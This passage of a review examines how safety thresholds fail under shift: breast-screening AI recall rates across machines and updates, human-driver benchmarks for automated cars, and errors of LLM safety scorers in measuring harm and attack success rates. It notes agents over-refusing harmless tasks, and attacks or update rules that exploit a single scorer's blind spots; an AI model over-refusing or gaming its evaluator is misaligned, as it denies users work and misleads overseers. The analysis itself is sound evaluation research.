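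Choosing a new cut-off does not always restore a system's usefulness. On one dataset, Li used the calibration data to find a different cut-off for Gemma-2, which raised the share of alerts it acted on from 55.2% to 60.5% and kept wrong labels at 3.6%. On the same dataset, Mistral could act on at most 38.0% of alerts within the limit at any cut-off, and its existing cut-off already achieved that, so its users would need a better model to act on more.

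Updates can cause the same problem as new data. In one training run, a conventional classifier met Li's limit without acting on any alerts. Li retrained it 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, and the problem did not recur. An acceptance rule that tested only for wrong labels would have accepted the useless version.

An update can also keep the safety limit but greatly increase people's workload. *CARE* tested four models for writing the summaries and chose new cut-offs for each. The limit on invented statements held for all four, but on consultations the share of summary sentences flagged for checking was 13.7% with Llama-3.3 and 62.0% with GPT-5. Doctors at a hospital that switched from Llama-3.3 to GPT-5 would have to check more than four times as large a share of the sentences.

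### Whether safe behaviour itself carries over

As the earlier robot examples showed, a system's learned safe behaviour can carry over to a new task without its cut-off, and vice versa. How far the behaviour carries over probably depends on the task. Avoiding collisions takes much the same skill in many rooms, but anonymising a record properly depends on the kind of record. The agent that used its customer-record tool on medical records repeated the action it had learned without carrying over the reason for it.

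Researchers would have to vary the new tasks in a controlled way to tell how far learned safety extends. They could train an agent to avoid two kinds of harm, such as leaking private data and making unauthorised payments. They would then test it on new wordings of those tasks, on new tools with the same dangers, and on a third kind of harm that never appeared in training, such as deleting files. They should also run these tests on a version of the agent without the safety training, because some new tasks may be easier to do safely.

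Suppose the harm rate fell from 20% to 5% on new wordings but only from 20% to 18% on deleting files. Two papers could each report one of these results, one encouraging and the other discouraging, and both would be correct about the tasks they tested. If the rate also fell to 5% on deleting files, the case for general safety would be much stronger. A developer with a limit of 10% harmful actions would need the result for deleting files before allowing the agent to delete them, however good the other results were.

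The researchers should also report how many harmless tasks the agent completes, because over-refusal would also lower the harm rate on new tasks. The drop from 20% to 5% would be impressive if the agent still completed nearly all its harmless tasks. If it completed only a quarter as many harmless tasks as before, doing less could account for the entire drop.

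## Thresholds in deployed systems across sites, devices and cities

Researchers choose when the data changes in an experiment, but in a hospital an X-ray machine upgrade may change the data without the people who run the AI hearing about it. Breast-cancer screening offers the best record of how such changes affect an AI, because screening services examine thousands of women in the same way every year and later learn which of them had cancer. None of the screening AIs described here learned continuously. Each changed only when its vendor released a new version, so when a threshold stopped working, the cause was usually something outside the AI.

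### Recall rates and operating points

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall women for further tests if their images look suspicious. The recall rate is the share of women they recall. In most European services, two people read each examination, and a panel often settles disagreements (arbitration). An AI reader scores each examination and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold called the operating point, so lowering it raises the recall rate.

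Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so most recalls are false alarms even with good readers. The recall rate is the usual warning sign that a threshold has moved, because it is available immediately, while a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

A screening service's recall rate can differ from its AI's because people usually make the final decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the introduction of AI-supported reading at 12 German sites. With the AI, radiologists recalled 37.4 of every 1,000 women for further tests and found 6.7 cancers, compared with 38.3 recalls and 5.7 cancers without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so differences between the two groups of women may explain part of the gain.

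### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019. Its vendor had set the operating point in advance at 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

Given one woman with a cancer found at screening and one without, Mia gave the higher score to the woman with cancer about 95% of the time. But its scores were generally too high for the vendor's cut-off, perhaps because nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of X-ray machine before.

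The vendor used 16,204 of the region's examinations to choose a new operating point. With the vendor's first choice, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the data. The jump came at different times on different machines, but always coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software to between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate hardly moved.

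The staggered upgrade dates make this evidence unusually strong for an observational study. A change in the patients would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, and nothing about the one machine that nobody upgraded suggests another explanation. A change control plan for Mia might never have applied, because the update was to another manufacturer's product.

The vendor set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old machine software and 0.4319 for the new, which lowered the recall rate to 13.0%. Mia then flagged 277 of the 303 cancers in the test set, compared with 298 before, so about 760 fewer women were recommended for recall for each additional cancer missed. The new recall rate was still more than double the first human reader's 5.4%, although that reader found only 261 of the cancers. Recalibration also had to wait for cancers to be found. There had been so few since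 the upgrade that the vendor needed 35 additional cases to set the second threshold reliably.

In 2023 the same region used a newer version of Mia in live screening, and staff paused all changes to the X-ray machines during the study. The vendor recommended recalibrating first, but de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that time and governance constraints prevented this. They reused thresholds from the older data instead, and Mia flagged 14.6% of the 10,889 women, compared with 13.0% before.

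Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 1.6 points in samples of this size. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation in recall rates or a change to the machines' software before the study began as explanations. The new version of Mia may also have contributed, as may a change in the patients, since routine screening found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 8.0. The data don't show how much each of these contributed to the rise.

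### Two London services

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied a Google AI at two London screening services with 12 sites. The AI ran silently, so its recommendations didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers used historical examinations to set an operating point for each service. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's, but after about two weeks it was far above that limit.

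| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, initial operating point | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted operating point | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

After the adjustment, the AI was two points above the first reader at service 1. It was still 5.3 points above at service 2, so one round of recalibration on fresh local data missed the target there. Almost a point of the improvement at service 1 came from the human reader recalling more women in the second period. A target tied to a human reader shifts when the reader changes, much as a comparison with the incumbent shifts with each update.

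As in Grampian, the AI could still rank the examinations well, but its cut-off failed. Kelly and colleagues point to the eight years between the tuning data and the live test, during which the services had bought newer machines, human readers had become more selective, and the mix of cases had changed. The newer machines alone could have had a large effect, since in the older data the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. But these changes happened together, so the London results don't show how much each contributed.

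The recall rate also varied so much from week to week that drift would have been hard to see. If a service screens 350 women a week and the AI's true recall rate is 6.7%, the weekly figure will vary between about 4% and 9% by chance alone, so a real rise to 9% could be mistaken for normal variation. Averaging over several weeks gives a steadier figure but delays detection of a real change.

Missed cancers are even harder to monitor. Service 1 found only 23 cancers during the whole study, so if the AI's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, it would have missed about two more. A developer can't enforce a minimum sensitivity with weekly data from one service.

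Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow patients after screening. In the same project's study of 115,973 past examinations, the AI caught 91.3% of the cancers found at that screening. Including cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, it caught 54.1%, and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The AI would therefore meet an 80% sensitivity floor only if cancers that appeared later were not counted.

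Because the AI scored every examination, Kelly and colleagues could work out how many women it would have recommended for recall in the later weeks at the initial operating point. Observational data can't show how readers would have behaved if the AI had recommended twice as many recalls, since they might have examined each one less carefully or begun to ignore the AI.

### Three makes of machine

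A single service can also need several thresholds at once. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI on 22,673 examinations from a Swiss screening service that used machines from three manufacturers. On the AI's scale of 0 to 100, they compared a common cut-off of 23 with separate cut-offs of 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE.

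| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, common cut-off | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Flagged, separate cut-offs | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Cancers caught, common cut-off | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Cancers caught, separate cut-offs | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |

Separate cut-offs reduced the number of flagged examinations by nearly a third, and the AI caught slightly more cancers overall. With the common cut-off, someone who watched only the recall rate (the share of examinations flagged) would have thought the Philips machine the best of the three, even though the AI was missing a third of the cancers on it. Using the recall rate as a stand-in for safety is dangerous because a high rate can reveal too many false alarms, but a low rate can be mistaken for good performance when the AI is missing cancers.

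Even with a separate cut-off for the Philips machine, the AI caught only 77.1% of cancers on it, while the radiologists had caught 94.3% without the AI. The cancers that screening found on that machine had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on the other two machines. This made the scores of women with and without cancer harder to separate, which no cut-off can fix. Blum and colleagues suspect the AI's training included too few Philips images, and advise services to consider not using an AI on a machine where it performs this badly.

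The figures probably overstate how well the separate cut-offs work, because there were too few cancers to choose the cut-offs on one set of data and test them on another. Only 35 of the women examined on the Philips machine had cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for the 77.1% runs from about 60% to 90%.

The rule for choosing the cut-offs, which maximises sensitivity plus specificity, also implicitly sets how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more cancer. With 130 cancers among 22,673 examinations, one percentage point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers and one percentage point of specificity is about 225 false alarms, so the rule accepts up to about 173 false alarms for each additional cancer caught. In a population with half as many cancers, it would accept about twice as many false alarms per cancer, without anyone having decided that catching a cancer there justified more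 of them.

### Calibrating on the wrong women

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, deliberately calibrated cut-offs on unsuitable groups to measure the effect of such mistakes. They used Swedish screening data to choose cut-offs for three AIs, meant to match the radiologists' detection rate. The table compares the results with those of a correctly calibrated cut-off and gives the range across the three AIs.

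| Cut-off chosen on | Used on | Cancers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE machines | Philips machines | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips machines | GE machines | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |
| Women aged 40–49 | All ages | +19% to +36% | +130% to +232% |
| Women aged 70–74 | All ages | −2% to −9% | −11% to −26% |
| Women with dense breasts | All women | +8% to +16% | +44% to +80% |

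The AIs were worse at recognising cancer in younger women, so they needed a lenient cut-off to match the radiologists in that group. That cut-off produced many false alarms among everyone else. A cut-off from the oldest women had the reverse effect. False positives always changed much more than detection did, which suggests that a service would notice too lenient a cut-off sooner than too strict a one.

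The Philips machines needed a stricter cut-off than the GE machines in Sweden, but a more lenient one in Switzerland. The AIs and the methods of choosing the cut-offs also differed. A service that switches to another AI therefore can't keep the old corrections for its machines, even if the machines and the patients stay the same.

### A new version of the AI

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial AI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, all from one model of Siemens machine. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. If a service flagged only the examinations that scored 10, the update would raise the share of examinations flagged from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the share of screen-detected cancers flagged from 87.1% to 93.5%.

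This fixed cut-off held up far better than Mia's did when the X-ray machines' software changed. This may be partly because both versions spread the examinations fairly evenly over the ten scores, which keeps the share scoring 10 near a tenth. A vendor that rescales its scores with every version can spare its customers some recalibration, though an even spread doesn't ensure that the right women get the high scores.

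The average also hides changes in individual women's scores. With the new version, 58 screen-detected cancers rose to a score of 10, while 11 that had scored 10 fell below it. Among cancers that surfaced between screenings, 23 rose and 24 fell, so the update brought no net gain for the cancers that screening most needs to catch earlier. An acceptance threshold based on the total would pass this update, and probably should, but a hospital that relied on the score alone would miss some cancers that the old version had flagged.

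### Groups of women at the same site

A threshold that suits a site on average may not suit every group there. According to Medical Xpress' *Age, race impact AI performance on digital mammograms, study finds* (2024), patients' age and race influenced the results of an FDA-approved AI on nearly 5,000 screening mammograms. Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for any group in their British data, but the AI recalled somewhat too many Asian women and women in their fifties, mainly at operating points that the sites didn't use.

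The clearest difference was between women attending for the first time and women with earlier images. The AI recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, while the first human reader recalled 11.8%. Among the other women, the rates calculated from the overall figures were about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for the reader. In a service with no first-time attenders, the AI's recall rate would therefore be almost two percentage points higher than the reader's. If 40% of the women were attending for the first time, it would be slightly lower than the reader's. A target such as "no more than two points above the first reader" is therefore harder to meet in some places than in others, even if the AI behaves identically with each woman.

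Most sites can't properly test a system on their smaller groups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a comparison accurate to within five points needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At their own detection rate of 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000. Their mixed-ethnicity group had 1,132 women and 21 cancers.

### What local calibration costs

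Published averages can't replace local data. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AIs working alone in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. When a woman with cancer was paired with a woman without it, the AI gave the higher score to the woman with cancer 89% of the time on average, but the researchers expected between 73% and 96% in a new setting. They conclude that each service has to validate an AI locally before using it. A service couldn't choose a cut-off from this figure alone, even if it were near the top of the range. Mia scored 95% on this measure in Grampian and would still have recalled nearly half the women.

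In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study to the London work, the developer used 10,000 examinations from each centre to choose an operating point, and said it would do the same before clinical use. A large service can supply that many examinations, but they must be recent. London's initial cut-offs also came from local data, but failed because the data were old.

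Some sites set the threshold according to how much work their staff can handle. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes an American hospital that wanted to speed up care for women at high risk. Its researchers used 114,229 past local mammograms to set the cut-off so that the top tenth of scores counted as high risk. This is a sensible way to allocate a limited number of fast appointments, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. If the hospital recalculated the top tenth every year, it would flag the same share of women even if the number of cancers doubled.

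### Human drivers as the floor for automated cars

Companies that run automated cars often use human drivers as the reference, reasoning that a car should crash no more often than the people it replaces. The threshold therefore varies with the drivers chosen for comparison, the roads and the time of day. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, explained in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it builds human benchmarks it can tailor to each operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which a car is designed to drive.

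A single national safety floor can be too lenient in some cities and too strict in others. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles nationally, but 2 in one city and 6 in another.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Quiet city | Busy city |
|---|---|---|
| Local human drivers | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Automated fleet | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| National floor | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The fleet meets the national floor in the quiet city, where it crashes 50% more often than local drivers, but breaches it in the busy city, where it crashes 25% less often than they do. A regulator who applied the national figure would therefore keep the fleet only in the city where it adds danger. Expanding from the quiet city to the busy one would also raise the fleet's overall crash rate, from 3.0 to 3.75 if it drove equal distances in both. Someone watching only the overall rate might wrongly attribute the rise to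 a software update.

Local benchmarks are hard to construct even within one city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises a benchmark for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The researchers who produced it had high confidence in a crash rate for a small part of the city, but later used a higher rate for the whole city, which makes any automated car look safer by comparison.

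More recent comparisons adjust for location in finer detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison by Di Lillo and colleagues of insurance claims against Waymo with a human benchmark calibrated by zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a later analysis of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that claim rates for the newer-car drivers were about 14% lower for property damage and 20% lower for injuries than for the overall population. A floor based on all human drivers is therefore easier to meet than one based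 on people in comparable cars, although Waymo met both easily.

Whether a fleet meets a safety threshold also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below it. If a rule required a 70% reduction, the fleet would meet it for injury crashes but not for police-reported crashes.

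All these rates depend on mileage as well as crash counts, and the pricing study takes its mileage from Waymo's own disclosures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, but this can't show whether crashes became rarer overall.

A fleet entering a new city has no local record. If local drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet has to drive about 1.5 million miles there without an injury crash to establish with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. For a kind of crash that humans have once in 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without one. Waymo's total across all its cities passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Pooling miles across cities reaches these totals sooner but assumes that the fleet's advantage over human drivers is similar in each city, which is what a local floor is meant to check.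 Pooling miles from before and after a software update assumes that the advantage is similar for both versions.

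## Studies of how the choice of scorer changes a safety score

Whether a chatbot's answer was harmful is a matter of judgement, whereas screening services eventually find out which women had cancer and car crashes leave a record. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the scorer is usually another language model, and its mistakes directly affect the measured harm rate.

### How the scorer's mistakes enter the harm rate

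A scorer's hit rate is its sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Together they determine the result:

measured rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests, and two scorers each catch 90% of those harmful answers. The first scorer also flags 2% of the harmless answers, so the measured rate is 10.8% (9% + 1.8%). The second flags 10% of the harmless answers, so the measured rate is 18% (9% + 9%). Under a limit of 15%, the model would pass only with the first scorer.

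False alarms matter most when the safety limit is strict. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still score about 2%, double a limit of 1%. It would pass the 299-test check described earlier, with no flags, only about 0.2% of the time. Missed harms make a model look safer than it is. If a scorer has no false alarms but catches only half of the harmful answers, 299 tests with no flags show that the true rate of harmful answers is below 2%, not 1%.

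A developer who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

For the second scorer, this gives (18 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Correcting a score for the judge's errors magnifies its uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate is inversely proportional to the square of the correction's denominator, which is the judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. One point of sampling error becomes 1.25 points if the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, and 2.6 points if the rates are 45% and 7%.

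*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates the scorer's error rates from a set of cases with human labels, so the rates are uncertain. If the scorer flags two of 100 answers that people labeled harmless, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. A measured harm rate of 10.8% would then correspond to a true rate between 4.6% and 11.8%, even if the developer knew the hit rate exactly.

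### One correction for two models

The correction fails if the scorer makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose models A and B both have a true harm rate of 10%. The scorer catches 90% of the harm in each, but its false-alarm rate is 2% on A and 10% on B, so the measured harm rates are 10.8% and 18%. A developer who estimated the error rates on A and applied them to B would adjust B's rate from 18% to 18.2%, which is further from the true 10%. Using the average false-alarm rate of 6% for both gives 5.7% for A and 14.3% for B, so the gap between two equally safe models grows from 7.2 points to 8.6. Any shared correction widens the gap, because it divides the difference by a number smaller than 1.

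Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found an example of the choice of scorer changing a safety score in a published comparison of two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 dangerous requests. They read the automated figures off a chart, so those figures are approximate.

| Harmful answers according to | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
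| Automated scorer | 12.5% | 21.1% |
| People | 8% | 10% |

The difference between the models was highly significant with the automated scorer (p ≈ 0.004) but not significant with human grading (p ≈ 0.38). Under a limit of 15%, Claude would have failed with the automated scorer and passed with human graders. If the human graders were right and the scorer caught every harmful answer, the scorer's false-alarm rate was about 5% for o1 and 12% for Claude.

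### When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must measure comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, and so do some published comparisons of AI attacks. In one, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the older one had a single try. A method with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

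Beyer and colleagues point out that counting rules like this also amplify the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 64% of requests when each request gets 50 tries.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate has to accurately measure what it is meant to measure. The requests must actually be dangerous, but when Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from a test set's category on political activities, they found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break the policy in question. Researchers also have to define what counts as harm, because otherwise nobody can work out how often the scorer is wrong. Many studies of attack success don't give a definition.

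A comparison of two systems can be invalid even if the same scorer is used for both and is equally accurate on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the scorer has a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second. The researchers therefore want evaluators to report the scorer's errors separately for each system. For a system that keeps learning, that means reporting them for each version.

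Few published comparisons meet this standard, and not all need to. Almost any plausible difference in the scorer's errors would be too small to explain a fall from 60% to 5%. But it could explain a difference of a few points, which is the size that most non-inferiority margins are meant to control.

### How far scorers disagree

Beyer and colleagues also made the largest comparison of two scorers. They ran 10 attack algorithms on 25 models and scored all 5,269,564 answers with two widely used scorers, one from the HarmBench benchmark and one from StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's scorer defines success more strictly and consistently gave lower attack success rates. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some algorithms and 24 for some models. Because the gap is uneven, a developer can't convert a limit from one scorer to the other by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and the choice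 of scorer can change which model looks safer.

Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these answers. They argue that where the scorers disagree, at least one must be wrong. That doesn't quite follow, because if one scorer uses a stricter definition, the gap between them can vary from model to model without either making a mistake. The gap will be larger for a model that often gives half-useful answers than for one that either refuses or complies in full. Whether the gap comes from mistakes or from definitions, a 15% limit under one scorer has no fixed equivalent under the other.

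Changing the scorer's instructions can affect a safety score as much as changing the scorer. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers of six other models under 12 versions of the grading instructions. The measured harm rate moved by up to 24.2 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing moved it by up to 20.1 points. The effect varied by topic, from 39.6 points for copyright to none for harassment.

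Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, compared seven safety scorers with reference labels on Chinese answers from four language models. The table covers about 35,000 answers to requests whose wording had been altered to test the models. About 20% of these answers were harmful according to the reference labels. The last column applies the formula above to each scorer's error rates.

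| Scorer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Resulting harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3Guard ("disputed" counted as safe) | 45.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 15.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard ("disputed" counted as unsafe) | 60.2% | 14.9% | 24.0% |
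| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 63.8% |

The highest harm rate is nine times the lowest, for essentially the same answers. Qwen3Guard can give a third verdict, "disputed", and depending on how it is counted, the result is either just under a 15% limit or well over it.

YuFeng-XGuard's harm rate is the closest to the reference rate of 20%, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. It missed more than a third of the harmful answers, and 44% of its flags were wrong. If only 2% of the answers had been harmful, and it had missed the same share of harmful answers and flagged the same share of harmless ones, it would have flagged about 13% of all answers.

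Overall accuracy does not show any of this. Six of the seven scorers agreed with the reference labels on 80% to 84% of the answers, but a scorer that labeled every answer harmless would also have agreed on 80%.

Language models produced the reference labels, and experts checked only a sample, including 20% of the cases in which three models had agreed. The labels also follow a single internal policy, which counts a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard labelled that translation safe, as many people would, so some of the "errors" in the table are disagreements about policy.

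*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four scorers against human labels on answers from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, accuracy was often close to 50%. HarmBench's scorer, for instance, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures understate how accurate scorers are in general, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's scorer had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that any scorer gets right.

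Taking a vote among several scorers is less effective than it sounds, because for some kinds of request in that study, the four scorers agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### The case for tracking one system with an imperfect scorer

A developer might accept all of this and reply that the comparison that matters is between this month's version and last month's. With the same scorer and the same requests, the mistakes should be the same each time and largely cancel. The arithmetic supports this. If the error rates stay constant,

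measured change = true change × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

If a scorer catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a rise in true harm from 10% to 12% moves the measured rate from 18% to 19.6%. Both measured rates are far too high, but the measured rate still rises, and the increase is only a fifth too small.

Zhang's results also offer some support. Changing the instructions moved the harm rates a lot, but the rankings of the six models under different instructions had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means identical order). Six models form 15 pairs, so this means that fewer than one pair swapped places on average.

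Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, make the fullest case for relying on differences between systems' scores. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models and retest them after updates, with no labelled safety benchmark in its language. In their tool, one model questions the system under test and another grades the conversation. When they varied the system, questioner and grader, the system had the largest effect on the score, at 0.52, followed by the questioner at 0.28 and the grader at 0.25. (Each figure is a share of the variation left after removing the other two effects, so they don't add up to 1.) They argue that graders' scores differ mostly in absolute level, and that these differences in level largely cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's, but they didn't measure how much. The questioner's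 effect doesn't cancel in the same way, so a developer has to keep the questioner fixed as well as the grader.

Some graders are too weak even for this purpose. Among conversations that GPT-5 rated as serious failures, the smallest grader, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor or acceptable. Graders with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the same conversations again. These percentages measure disagreement with GPT-5's original ratings, so they don't include mistakes that the graders share with GPT-5.

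The tool also responded to real differences in safety, separating ordinary models almost perfectly from copies whose refusals had been disabled. An update rarely changes a system that much, though. For ordinary models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, so detecting a decline of two or three points would require many runs.

### Do the errors stay constant?

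The defence depends on the scorer making the same mistakes on every version. Beyer and colleagues have the most relevant evidence, because four of their 25 models derive from the same Mistral 7B. Even among these four, the gap between the two scorers varied considerably. This weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, since the gap also depends on how often each version does harm. If one scorer has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the other has rates of 60% and 5%, their scores will differ by 5 points on a version that never does harm and by 17.5 points on one that does harm half the time, even though neither scorer's error rates have changed.

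A result from Yang and colleagues needs the same caution. Disagreement with the reference labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of scorer and topic after the requests were altered. But the altered requests also produced far more harmful answers, which these scorers often miss, so disagreement could rise even if the scorers' error rates stayed the same. At constant error rates, Llama Guard 4 would disagree with the labels on 9% of answers if 2% were harmful and on 18% if 20% were. The share of harmful answers that scorers caught under each kind of alteration is stronger evidence. For two of the 21 kinds, no scorer caught more than 27%, so the form of an answer clearly can change a scorer's errors.

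An update can also change the form of answers, making them longer, more hedged or more technical. Suppose an update lowers the true rate of harmful answers from 10% to 8%, but its new style leads the scorer to wrongly flag 6% of harmless answers instead of 2%. If the scorer catches 90% of harmful answers both before and after the update, the measured rate of harm rises from 10.8% to 12.7%, and an acceptance rule would probably reject the update even though it reduced harm.

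The opposite error, where the measured rate falls while true harm rises, is more dangerous. If true harm rises from 10% to 15% over ten updates while the scorer's hit rate drops from 90% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 10.8% to 9.2%. An acceptance rule that uses one scorer could cause this systematically, because it favours updates whose harm that scorer misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the same effect in attacks that try many outputs against a single scorer and end up selecting those it misjudges.

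Scorer error is less likely to explain a large change in a score than a small one. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier raised Llama's measured rate from 5.8% to 33.5%, which is probably too large a rise to come from scorer error. Scorer error could more easily explain Gemma's rise from 2.1% to 8.5%, because the scorer's false-alarm rates for o1 and Claude seem to have differed by about as much. Researchers would need human labels for successive versions of one system to settle whether the scorer's errors stay constant, and none of these studies collected them.

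### Detecting a change in the scorer

The scorer can also change while the system stays the same. A company may score its tests with a commercial model, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that providers often update or withdraw such models without notice. Someone may also rewrite the scorer's instructions, and in Zhang's experiment that alone moved a harm rate by 20 points.

Developers can detect a change in the scorer by storing a set of answers with their original verdicts and rescoring them at every update. If the scorer flagged 108 of 1,000 stored answers in January and flags 180 of the same answers in June, the scorer has changed. Comparing individual verdicts as well as totals also catches changes that cancel out, such as 40 new flags and 40 lost ones, which would leave the total at 108. Some verdicts flip by chance, so scoring the set several times at the start helps establish how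 many flips are normal.

Gautam and colleagues treat a changed scorer as a new instrument whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, so the developer has to score both the old and the new version of the system with it. The measured limit may also need to change. If a scorer has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, a measured limit of 15% corresponds to a true harm rate of 14.8%. If a new scorer has the same hit rate but a false alarm rate of 10%, keeping the limit at 15% lowers the highest permitted true rate to 6.25%. To keep the same safety floor, the developer would have to raise the measured limit to 21.8%.

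A developer who can download the scorer's weights can prevent this kind of drift by freezing the scorer. A frozen scorer may still become less accurate as the system's answers grow less like those the scorer was trained on.

### Detecting a change in the answers

To find out whether an update has made a system's answers harder to judge, people have to label a sample of the new version's answers, called an anchor set, without seeing the scorer's verdicts. The developer then has to compare the scorer's hit and false-alarm rates on this sample with those for the previous version. Scoring old answers again can't reveal this change. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains why a high reliability statistic can't replace this check. The statistic depends partly on which answers are in the sample, so it doesn't show how often the scorer is right. The paper recommends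 reporting the scorer's miss and false-alarm rates against trusted labels, with their uncertainty.

The developer also needs to check whether the labelers' standard has shifted. It can do this by having them relabel some answers from the first anchor set each time, without telling them which ones are old.

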